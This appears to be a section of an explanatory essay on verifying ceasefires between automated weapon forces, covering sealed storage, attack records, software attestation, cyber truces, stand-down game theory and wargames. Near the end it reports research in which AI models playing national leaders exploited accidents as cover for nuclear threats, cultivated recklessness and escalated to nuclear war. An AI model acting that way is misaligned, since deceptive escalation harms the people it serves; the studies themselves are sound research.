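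Altmann and Sauer also consider an agreement between the leading military powers to limit or rule out encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and to put targets such as nuclear weapons off limits. This would set rules in advance and, by keeping swarms apart, make waiting less dangerous. If two swarms that fly at 100 kilometres an hour must stay 50 kilometres apart, each side has half an hour before the other's swarm could reach its own. But Altmann and Sauer doubt that any country with such weapons would accept the loss of military capability, and they prefer a ban.

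Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz have suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the one the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 for their ships and aircraft at sea. It would set common rules for encounters before a war, when a government can usually hold back safely, but it would not stop any weapon automatically. In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre asked whether the United States, Russia and China have any room to agree on rules of the road for military AI. He is less hopeful about slowing automated fighting enough for people to step in. He told 80,000 Hours that a speed limit on warfare seemed appealing but that he did not know how to impose one, since each side is under pressure to react faster than the other.

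None of these proposals provides an operator that could stop both forces. Two governments at war would be very unlikely to give a third party the power to block their weapons. They might accept it once a ceasefire had begun, when they had already promised not to attack. For example, their long-range drones could require a launch code from a neutral centre as well as one from their own headquarters. The centre could prevent a launch by withholding its code, unless either army had secretly changed the software that checks for it.

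## Proposals for checking that automated weapons have stood down

A neutral launch centre could prevent attacks only if each army's drones could not take off without the centre's code, and a rival cannot check that from outside. Altmann and Sauer pointed out in 2017 that the only difference between a weapon that waits for an operator and one that doesn't might be a checkbox on a screen. They thought no state would let inspectors examine its weapons' software, and that a state that did could change it back within minutes of the inspection.

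A stand-down takes forces out of combat on order, by having them hold fire or by disarming, recalling or storing them. It can be hard to check because a drone whose software is set not to attack looks the same as one that is about to attack.

### How quickly a force could start again

Stand-down measures differ most in how long the force needs before it can attack again, called the time to resume. The times in this table are illustrative and exclude flight time to the target.

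| Measure | What the owner must do to resume | Time to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Order to hold fire | Send a new order | Seconds |
| Software lock | Send an unlocking code or reload the attack software | Seconds to minutes |
| Warheads or batteries removed | Bring the parts back and fit them | Minutes if they are next to the drones, hours if they are elsewhere |
| Sealed storage far from the front | Break the seals, move the drones forward and arm them | Hours to days |
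| Destruction | Build or buy new drones | Weeks to months |

Removing the batteries from small drones is a weak measure because the drones' owner can easily buy spares. Warheads are harder to replace, though crews can improvise them from other ammunition.

A large force becomes ready to fight again in stages. Suppose 50 technicians have to fit warheads to 2,000 drones, and each drone takes one technician ten minutes. The job takes six hours and 40 minutes, but the first 50 drones are ready after ten minutes and 300 are ready within an hour. Negotiators should therefore work out how long the force would need to prepare the smallest attack that would do serious damage.

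A stand-down protects the other side only if it has enough warning to defend itself:

$$t_{\text{resume}} > t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}}$$

Here $t_{\text{resume}}$ is the time from the first step towards an attack until the first weapon arrives, including its flight time. The other side needs $t_{\text{detect}}$ to notice a change and $t_{\text{respond}}$ to get its defences ready.

Drones under a software lock and parked five kilometres from their targets could resume attacks in four minutes, because unlocking them takes one minute and the flight takes three at 100 kilometres an hour. If the other side's air-defence crews needed ten minutes to reach their posts, it would take 11 minutes to respond even if it somehow got an alarm within a minute. Even instant detection would not be enough. If the drones were 50 kilometres away, the flight would take 30 minutes and the other side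 would have time to respond, but almost entirely because of the distance.

Suppose 500 drones are in a sealed warehouse with their warheads at another site. Loading the trucks takes two hours, the drive takes another two, arming the first batch takes an hour, and the flight takes an hour, so the time to resume is six hours. An alarm sounds when the owner breaks the seals and starts loading. Monitors need half an hour to rule out a false alarm, and the other side then needs three hours to bring its defences back to full readiness. That leaves a margin of two and a half hours.

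The margin depends on the alarm working. If it failed and inspectors visited only once a day, the drones could be gone for almost 24 hours before anyone noticed. Without sensors, inspectors would have to visit more often than once every three hours.

### Counted and sealed storage

The owner first declares how many drones it has and where it will store them. Inspectors count the drones on arrival, record a serial number for each and open some to check that they are real. They then close the building with numbered seals that cannot be opened without visible damage, and switch on sensors around it. When an alarm sounds, they check the camera footage and, if necessary, go in and count again.

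Kemp suggests distributed acoustic sensing for places where an army gathers its weapons. This uses a fibre-optic cable as a long row of microphones. A laser sends pulses down the cable, and tiny imperfections in the glass scatter some of the light back. Footsteps or a truck shake the cable and change the returning light. The time the light takes to return shows where the cable shook, since light takes about ten millionths of a second to travel one kilometre down the cable and back. Burying the cable requires a trench, which would be easier to dig around a warehouse in the rear than near the front.

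Opening a sample of drones protects against dummies. If 50 of the 500 were empty shells and inspectors opened 20 at random, they would have about a 12 percent chance of missing all the shells. If they opened 45, the chance would be below 1 percent.

Successful checks would show that the declared drones had arrived and had probably stayed there. They would not reveal drones the owner had hidden elsewhere, and a factory making 100 a day could replace all 500 in five days. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, therefore want routine inspections wherever states develop, test, manufacture or store such weapons. Such inspections would be much harder for small drones assembled in workshops than for large ones that need an airfield.

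The owner could also interfere with the sensors, or set off false alarms until the monitors stopped taking them seriously. Seals and alarms would make sure the other side found out if an army openly took its drones back, but they would not physically stop it.

States have more experience with physical inspections than with records of attacks or software checks. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) points to inspections under the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. He also notes that some signs of armament are visible from outside, such as bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. These signs would help inspectors check large reusable drones, but a one-way attack drone can carry its explosive inside the body, so inspectors would have to open or scan it.

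### Tamper-resistant records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, were trying to verify a ban on autonomous attacks that would still allow remote-controlled ones. They considered it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon had no hidden autonomous setting. They proposed checking afterwards whether a person had ordered each attack:

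1. An operator selects a target and orders the attack from a console. The console records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. Software computes a hash of the recording. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the recording, and nobody can reconstruct the recording from it.
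3. A "glass box" on the console, so called because its hardware and software are open to inspection, stores the hash with the time of the order. It sends both to a second glass box on the weapon.
4. The box on the weapon detects the shot and records the time, along with a hash of the weapon's own data. The order must come before the shot.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes and times. The state keeps the recordings.
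6. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the recording and computes the hash again. If the hashes match, nobody has changed the recording since the attack.

The parties to a ceasefire could use these records to investigate late attacks. Suppose a drone hits a depot at 12:20, twenty minutes after the deadline. If the order is timed 11:50, the strike was residual fire. If it is timed 12:10, the order was given after the ceasefire began, and the record identifies the officer who gave it. The injured side would still have to decide whether the officer's government was behind the attack, but it would have much better evidence than the physical damage alone provides.

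An inspector could also check that a weapon had recorded no attacks since the last visit. That would show only that it had not attacked during that time, because the glass box does not prevent later attacks.

A recording could be staged even if its hash matches. A government could film an operator pretending to choose a target that the software had already chosen. Altmann suggests looking for attacks in which the weapons reacted too fast for a person, or in which a swarm split into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. A government could also use weapons without glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, but a government could leave some off the register, just as it could hide drones from a storage agreement.

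Weapons that destroy themselves when they attack need a different arrangement, since the box on board would be lost. Altmann proposes that the weapon send its data to the control station just before it attacks, and that the station compute both hashes. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no radio link, so it could not have done this. Its launch crew could at most have recorded when they launched it and what targets they had loaded.

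Altmann expects the treaty organisation to wait months for the original recordings, though probably not much more than a year, so that the recordings no longer reveal useful military information. A ceasefire could collapse long before then, so the parties would have to make an exception for any attack after the deadline and hand over the record within, say, a day.

The scheme uses ordinary components. Hash functions are widely used, and Altmann says armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks. He expects the extra cost to be negligible. But in 2024 he wrote that the scheme still needed development and testing, and that researchers had to study systematically how a state might cheat. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Altmann disagrees about checks made after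 an attack, but he is about as pessimistic as the commission about checking the software in advance.

### Attestation of a weapon's software

Attestation is a cryptographic report by a device of what software it is running, which another party can check. It could show that a software lock was in place without an inspector visiting every drone. One common design works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a chip, where the device's other software cannot read it, and publishes a matching public key.
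2. When the device starts, a small permanent program computes a hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and the chip stores the results.
3. An inspector sends the device a new random number.
4. The chip signs the stored hashes and the random number with its secret key.
5. The inspector checks the signature with the public key and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. The random number shows that the reply is new, so the owner cannot reuse last week's.

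A correct reply shows that a chip holding that key measured the approved software when it started. It does not show what the software does, whether an attacker has altered it since then, or whether the chip controls the weapon. An owner could leave the attested chip in place and connect a second computer to the motors and the firing circuit. Inspectors would still have to open some of the drones and trace the wiring.

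If each drone reports its status once an hour, its owner can load attack software just after a report and have almost an hour before the next one is due. Reports every minute would help, but they need a dependable link and reveal where the drones are. A missing report might mean that someone is preparing an attack, or only that a battery has gone flat.

**Undeclared devices.** An inspector who receives correct replies from 1,000 drones can't tell from them whether another 100 are hidden in a barn. The owner could also remove the attested chips, leave them on a shelf answering queries, and fly the drones with other computers. No government could keep track of every small consumer computer that might fly a drone. Attestation is therefore much more useful for drones in counted storage, where inspectors know which devices should be replying.

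**Trust in the chip.** Each side would have to believe that the manufacturer had kept no copies of the keys and had not issued false ones. A government would probably distrust a chip made by its enemy or its enemy's allies. The owner can also spend months attacking the chip in its own laboratory, and anyone who extracts the key can forge the chip's reports. Researchers extracted the attestation key from Intel processors in 2018 with an attack called Foreshadow, and extracted keys from newer Intel server processors in 2025 with TEE.fail, which needed physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment.

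The two sides could reduce this risk by buying a large batch of simple chips from a third country. Each side would take apart a random sample, and they would use the rest. This protects against a hidden flaw in many of the chips, but not against an owner who extracts a key after getting the drone back.

A hash reveals almost nothing about the software, but an inspector has to know which software the approved hash belongs to and what that software does. An attack drone's source code could reveal how the drone recognises targets and what confuses its sensors. Altmann thinks armed forces would consider an inspection of the code much too intrusive. If both sides trusted a neutral laboratory, it could examine the code and publish only the hash.

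For a stand-down, it might be easier to replace the drones' combat software with a short public program that keeps the firing circuit disconnected and answers attestation requests. Both sides could read every line of this program, and the inspector would never need to see the combat software. The owner could reload the combat software later, but the next attestation report would show the change if the chip was trustworthy.

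Attestation is already used commercially on personal computers and cloud servers, but no two hostile armies are publicly known to have used it to check each other's weapons. The closest policy research concerns data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to verify agreements on AI development that uses thousands of high-end chips, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. If one failed, the others could still catch a violation. Many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, according to the paper.

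Drones are harder to check than data centres in some respects. A data centre with thousands of chips is a large building with a large electricity supply, and few companies make the chips. A drone can run on one cheap computer, and its owner expects it to move. But a drone in storage doesn't have to do any useful work, so the approved program can be very simple, whereas inspectors at a data centre have to distinguish permitted from forbidden AI work that may be running on the same kind of chip.

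### Cyber operations, where there is nothing to count

A government that stops its cyberattacks can keep copies of its malicious software anywhere, so inspectors can't seal the software away as they could weapons in a warehouse. Deleting one copy in front of an inspector doesn't prove that no others exist. Software the government has already hidden in an enemy's network might need only a short command to start working.

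The weakest way to stand down is an order to stop attacking, which the government can reverse in seconds. A government could go further and remove its software from the enemy's networks, as UN DPPA's *Addressing the Malicious Use of Information and Communications Technologies in Mediation Processes* (2024) suggests for peace agreements. The guidance also suggests that the parties disclose the software flaws they have used. Disclosure comes closest to destroying a weapon, because once the enemy has repaired the flaw, the attacker has to find another. A government would be reluctant to disclose a flaw, since it might be using the same one against other countries.

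Sean Kane and Govinda Clayton's *Cyber Ceasefires* (2021), published in the Center for Security Studies' *CSS Mediation Resources*, was one of the first studies of how cyber operations might affect the negotiation and implementation of ceasefires. Kane and Clayton wrote that peace negotiators had no guidance on whether or how to adapt. They also warned that leaving cyberattacks out of a ceasefire creates ambiguity that either side could exploit, and Kemp's worry about ambiguity comes from their study.

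Kemp still prefers to keep cyber restraint separate from the main agreement, partly because there are few precedents between states and partly because an attack by a rogue group could end a fragile truce. But he thinks negotiators should at least raise the subject, and they could try to define a cyberattack and agree on basic principles of restraint. Experts from both sides could work out the details in separate talks. If those talks produced a separate agreement, he would link it to the main ceasefire.

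UN DPPA, the UN's political and peacebuilding department, sees drawbacks in both a separate agreement and a clause in the main agreement. A separate agreement can be more detailed, but leaders may treat it as peripheral, while a clause has more standing but may be too vague to monitor. When the department published its guidance in December 2024, no dedicated agreement covered cyber operations in an armed conflict. The Global Observatory's *Adapting Peacemaking to Conflict in the Digital Age* (2025) says that few ceasefires or peace agreements explicitly acknowledge the digital side of a war. At a meeting described by the Paris Peace Forum (2026), most experts agreed that the idea of a digital ceasefire was worth exploring but debated how it would work in practice.

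The evidence from recent truces is thin. Tech Policy Press' *For true peace ceasefires must address digital warfare too*, an opinion piece about the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, criticised the parties for leaving cyberattacks out of their ceasefire demands. Klepper (2026), in *Shaky ceasefire unlikely to stop cyberattacks from Iran-linked hackers for long*, reported that on 8 April 2026, the day the next truce began, hackers who supported Iran said it would not end their retaliation. One leading group, Handala, spoke of a temporary postponement. SecurityWeek quoted Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, a company that sells protection against such attacks, who expected attacks on American organisations to increase after the ceasefire. A count of attacks before and after each truce would be much better evidence than these threats and predictions.

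Internet shutdowns are easier to deal with than cyberattacks because the government that controls the network is usually responsible, and outsiders can measure when traffic returns. After the 2022 ceasefire in northern Ethiopia, the state telephone company announced that it had restored service to 27 towns and cities in Tigray. In December 2022, a shutdown in Myanmar's Rakhine state complicated talks on an informal truce because leaders of the Arakan Army, one of the armed groups involved, had difficulty discussing the terms with their commanders in the field.

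An automated force would have the same problem if a cyberattack cut off its headquarters during a ceasefire, and a similar attack could disable the alarms at a sealed warehouse. Even if negotiators left other cyberattacks to a separate agreement, the ceasefire could forbid interference with the networks that carry stop orders and monitoring data. It could also set rules for when these systems fail. If the warehouse alarms went down, for example, inspectors could have the right to enter and count the drones within two hours, whether or not anyone had established who caused the failure.

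## Whether a rival would rely on a stand-down

Seals, attack records and attestation can make a government more confident, but not certain, that its rival has stood down. How confident it needs to be depends on what it would gain if both sides stood down and what it would lose if it stood down alone.

### The stand-down game

Suppose two governments each decide whether to stand down or stay armed, and neither can see the other's choice in advance. For one of them, the four possible outcomes have these values:

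| | Rival stands down | Rival stays armed |
|---|---|---|
| Government stands down | $a$ | $s$ |
| Government stays armed | $t$ | $d$ |

If $p$ is the chance that the rival stands down, standing down is at least as good as staying armed when

$$pa + (1-p)s \ge pt + (1-p)d$$

If $a$ is greater than $t$, this rearranges to

$$p \ge \frac{d-s}{(a-t)+(d-s)}$$

Here $d-s$ is the loss from standing down alone, and $a-t$ is how much better it is to join a stand-down than to exploit one.

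Suppose $a=10$, $t=7$, $d=4$ and $s=-10$. Compared with staying armed, standing down leaves the government 3 better off if its rival also stands down and 14 worse off if it doesn't. The government therefore needs to be at least 14/17, or about 82 percent, sure that its rival will stand down. If it were only 80 percent sure, it would stay armed, even though it prefers mutual peace to any other outcome.

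The government could keep a reserve to defend itself if the rival cheats. If that raised $s$ from −10 to 1, the threshold would fall to 50 percent. But the rival would probably want a reserve too. Suppose the rival's reserve lowers $a$ to 8, because peace is less safe, and $t$ to 6, because the rival is harder to exploit. The threshold then rises to 60 percent. Interceptors make a better reserve than long-range drones, because they protect their owner without threatening the rival much.

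Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this kind of game a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on a possible race to build superintelligent AI. It has two stable outcomes, one where both sides cooperate and one where neither does. Two governments that both want peace can get stuck not cooperating because each doubts the other.

If $t$ is greater than $a$, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and even a government certain that its rival would stand down would do better by staying armed. If $t$ is 12 and the other values are as before, a government that fully trusted its rival would do better by standing down if the penalty for cheating while its rival complied were more than 2. If monitors caught only half of all cheating, the penalty would have to be more than 4.

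Repeated dealings can do the same job. Suppose the two sides renew the stand-down every day until one catches the other cheating, after which both stay armed for good. If $\delta$ is the chance on any day that their dealings continue to the next, and cheating goes unnoticed for $n$ days, honesty pays when

$$\delta^n \ge \frac{t-a}{t-d}$$

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 25 percent. If monitors notice cheating after one day, a 25 percent chance of continuing is enough. If they take ten days, the chance has to be at least 87 percent. This reasoning doesn't apply to a surprise attack that wins the war, because the loser gets no chance to retaliate.

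Automated weapons may raise $t$. Altmann and Sauer argue that these weapons strengthen the incentive to attack first, because they put few soldiers at risk, can be cheap, and can attack in swarms that are hard to stop. The size of that incentive depends on the other side's defences, so the same two governments could be in a trust dilemma one year and a prisoner's dilemma the next.

### Commitment problems

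In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments fight, since war is costly and some settlement would usually leave both sides better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem. Two governments may both prefer a settlement today, but one may refuse to sign if the other will later have a reason to break the agreement and nobody can prevent that.

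A stand-down can shift the balance of power if one side can resume fighting faster than the other. If one side needs three days to get its drones out of storage and the other needs three hours, then a week into the truce the faster side is in a stronger position than it was during the war and can demand better terms. The slower side can foresee this and may refuse to store its drones, even if it believes its rival is sincere today. Negotiators should therefore try to make both sides need about the same amount of time to resume fighting.

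Inspectors can't solve a commitment problem just by confirming that the drones are in storage. Katzke and Futerman distinguish verification, which lets each side see whether the other is cheating but doesn't change the payoffs, from commitment, which changes them enough to remove the gain from cheating. They doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to a state's survival.

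Standing down in stages greatly reduces what a government loses if it has misjudged its rival, and each completed stage gives it some evidence of whether the rival will comply with the next. But if each side stores a tenth of its drones at a time and all four payoffs shrink to a tenth, the threshold is still 82 percent, because it depends only on their ratios. The early stages are safer because most of the force is still armed. The last few are the hardest, and a rival that planned to cheat would probably wait for them.

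Katzke and Futerman cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side often exposes the other's military secrets. In a later study, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that agreements are least likely to succeed when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is used throughout a country's armed forces and economy. Both conditions apply to small drones. Drones in a sealed warehouse are easier to verify, because inspectors can count them without learning how the army uses them.

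### Stray attacks

Even a rival that stands down in good faith will have some strays, about ten in a force of 10,000 if one drone in a thousand fails to stop. For a 90 percent chance of complete silence, the failure rate $q$ has to satisfy

$$(1-q)^{10{,}000} = 0.9$$

which gives about 1 in 95,000. That is nearly a hundred times stricter than the limit of one mine in 1,000 that the rules for air-dropped anti-personnel mines allow to remain active after 120 days.

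It would also be difficult to show that a drone met this standard. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 95,000, engineers would need about 285,000 test stops in a row without a failure. Even then, the tests might not reproduce the jamming at the front.

Automatic retaliation would make these failures much more dangerous. Suppose each attack provokes $r$ attacks in reply on average, and each reply provokes further replies at the same rate. If $r$ is less than 1, ten stray attacks lead to a total of

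$$\frac{10}{1-r}$$

That is 20 attacks if $r$ is 0.5 and 100 if it is 0.9. If $r$ is 1 or more, the average total has no limit, and the exchange can easily become a new war. A false alarm can start the exchange, since, as Altmann and Sauer point out, software might mistake the glint of the sun for a rocket flame.

The agreement could instead say that neither side will retaliate for a small number of late attacks. If an honest force averages ten per truce, it will exceed a limit of 20 only about once in 600 truces. But a rival that knew the limit could add ten deliberate attacks and still stay within it more than half the time. Jamming that cut off a hundred drones at once would also push an honest force over the limit. The two sides would therefore have to consider where and when the attacks happened as well as their number. Accidental attacks should become rarer with time and come mostly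 from places with bad communications, while deliberate ones are more likely to hit valuable targets.

A delay before any retaliation would help for the same reason. After two hours, many strays would have run out of power or received the order, and an officer could see whether the attacks were dying away. Meanwhile, the army could keep shooting down incoming drones, since interception doesn't hit anything on the other side. Altmann and Sauer mention a claim by supporters of autonomous weapons that these could wait before returning fire because they have no instinct for self-preservation. Waiting is much harder to justify if the late attacks are killing people.

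The delay should also be long enough for the two sides to begin a joint investigation. A full inquiry might take days, but the attacking side could quickly report which drone was responsible, when it last received an order and whether others had the same fault. If the agreement required this report within, say, an hour, a failure to provide it would be useful evidence.

### Who is responsible for a stray machine

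A stray drone's attack is better read as the state's own violation of the armistice than as a private person's, because the state chose the drone's instructions and sent it out. The attack would be easier to forgive as a private violation, which under the Hague rules does not entitle the other side to denounce the armistice. But if a state could disown its drones' mistakes, it would have less reason to give them timers and receivers, and it could disguise deliberate attacks as faults. The clearest exception is a drone that a private hacker has taken over, although the other side might still blame the state for poor security.

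A state can be responsible for a late attack without the armistice ending, because the other side may denounce the armistice only if the violation is serious. The parties could agree beforehand that the owner must pay for every late attack, whatever the cause, but that an attack is serious only if the owner ordered it, failed to report it or left the fault uncorrected. They would need to state this explicitly in a ceasefire between automated forces.

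### RAND's wargame of 2020

RAND's wargame on autonomous systems was set in a future where China was the dominant power in East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, published a move-by-move account of the game in December 2020.

In the game, Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, while China only watched. China then followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship, then shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine. China fired missiles at the two fleets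 and declared victory after they withdrew. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

Yuna Huh Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone much caring. In the game, the first human deaths raised tensions sharply. This suggests that the parties to a ceasefire could tolerate stray attacks on unmanned equipment more easily than attacks that kill people. But the attacks on unmanned ships and aircraft led to the sinking of the submarine, so that tolerance should have limits.

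According to RAND, the players also switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. Switching them back would be an obvious way to signal de-escalation, but a rival usually cannot see the setting from outside. RAND also judged that machines would be worse than people at reading such signals, though the game did not test this.

RAND thought escalation was less likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, which was roughly how Japan and the United States operated. According to the Sasakawa account, this left them reacting to China, which relied more on AI for decisions. A government might therefore worry that keeping people in charge during a truce would put it at a disadvantage. In *Disrupting Deterrence*, a separate RAND study of eight technologies, Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues also judged that interacting forms of automation carry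 very significant risks for stable deterrence. Neither study tested whether two automated forces could keep a ceasefire.

### Wargames with AI models

Researchers have since had AI models play the governments. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a game close to the stand-down game with $t$ greater than $a$. In each round, two models chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The prompt ranked attacking a rival that held back as the best outcome, then mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and holding back while the rival attacked as the worst. Chupilkin ran 320 games with four models, 80 games under each set of conditions.

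| Conditions | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds, no messages | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% |

A standard argument explains the result when the end is known. Both players attack in the last round because no later round depends on their restraint. Each can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Truces with a fixed expiry date could have the same weakness, though governments can extend a truce and the models could not extend the game.

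Messages reduced the number of wars even though they were not binding. But in the wars that remained, one side more often attacked while the other held back, so some players probably trusted a promise they should not have. The game also left no room for forgiveness, because a single attack ended it and no attack was accidental. Chupilkin warns against generalising from the models to states.

An earlier study also found large differences between models. In 2025, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that produced nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this greatly lowered their scores.

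Payne's later crisis simulation, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), did include accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. The program told the model about the accident but showed its rival only the action. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme.

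The models sometimes tried to exploit their accidents. Claude reasoned that its rival might mistake an accident for part of a deliberate strategy, which would give Claude cover for nuclear threats. Gemini planned to use the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given it. A government could likewise be tempted to say nothing about a stray attack that had frightened its enemy. An agreement that required prompt reports of such attacks would make silence riskier.

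Payne also found that after a move at the nuclear level, opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. On a scale that ends at 1,000, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. But only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier wargame in which 107 national security experts and simulated players run by language models faced a fictional crisis between the United States and China. A weapon in automatic mode misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the players had to choose how to respond. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

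That sensitivity is a problem for all these studies. League and Dawson let their AI players write their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose from a list, which may partly explain why their results differed from his. They also ran a set of Napoleonic games, in which the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test of whether nine models make different nuclear choices when only the language of the prompt changes.

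So the percentages are poor predictions of what a government would do, or of how often drones would restart a war. They are still a reason not to let such models decide whether to retaliate during a truce. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody can yet verify that an advanced model will avoid catastrophic escalation, and that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if both sides made decisions with such models. A ceasefire could avoid part of this problem by leaving retaliation decisions to people.

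### Could machine failures be easier to excuse?

A rival could arguably forgive a machine's failure more easily than a soldier's. A soldier who fires after a ceasefire begins may lie about why, and his commander may not know. With a drone, investigators could run the same software on the recorded sensor data to see whether it would attack again. The owner could then ground every drone with the same fault, and giving up some of its military strength would also be good evidence of its sincerity.

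The records would matter most if the force were otherwise very reliable. Suppose a drone attacks after the deadline. If one drone in 1,000 normally fails to stop, a force of 10,000 that has been ordered to stand down will almost certainly have at least one late attack, so the attack is very weak evidence that the rival broke its promise. If the rate is 1 in 95,000, the same force has only a 10 percent chance of any late attack, so the evidence is much stronger.

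In 100 truces like the second one, the rival would be honest in 90, and nine of those would have a late attack. The rival would be cheating in the other ten. If all ten of those also had a late attack, the chance that a rival was honest after such an attack would be 9 in 19, or 47 percent, which is well below the 82 percent threshold and slightly below the 50 percent one. With better drones, incidents would be rarer and each would look more suspicious.

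Now suppose an honest rival can produce a convincing record 80 percent of the time, and a cheat can forge one 10 percent of the time. Among the same 100 truces, an average of 7.2 honest rivals and one cheat would produce a convincing record after a late attack. A rival with such a record is about 88 percent likely to be honest, which is high enough for the government to stay stood down even without a reserve.

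These numbers are only illustrative, and the 10 percent for forgery may be optimistic if the owner controls both the drone and its records. Some records would also burn up with the drone. And a fault in one drone could recur in thousands of others, because they may be running the same software, which isn't usually a worry with a soldier's mistake.

A government also has to want to accept the excuse. The United States did in April 2026, when it excused Iran's late missiles and drones without seeing any logs. If one of those drones had killed Americans, a convincing record might have helped Washington keep the truce, but Washington would still have had to explain to the victims' families why it was not retaliating.
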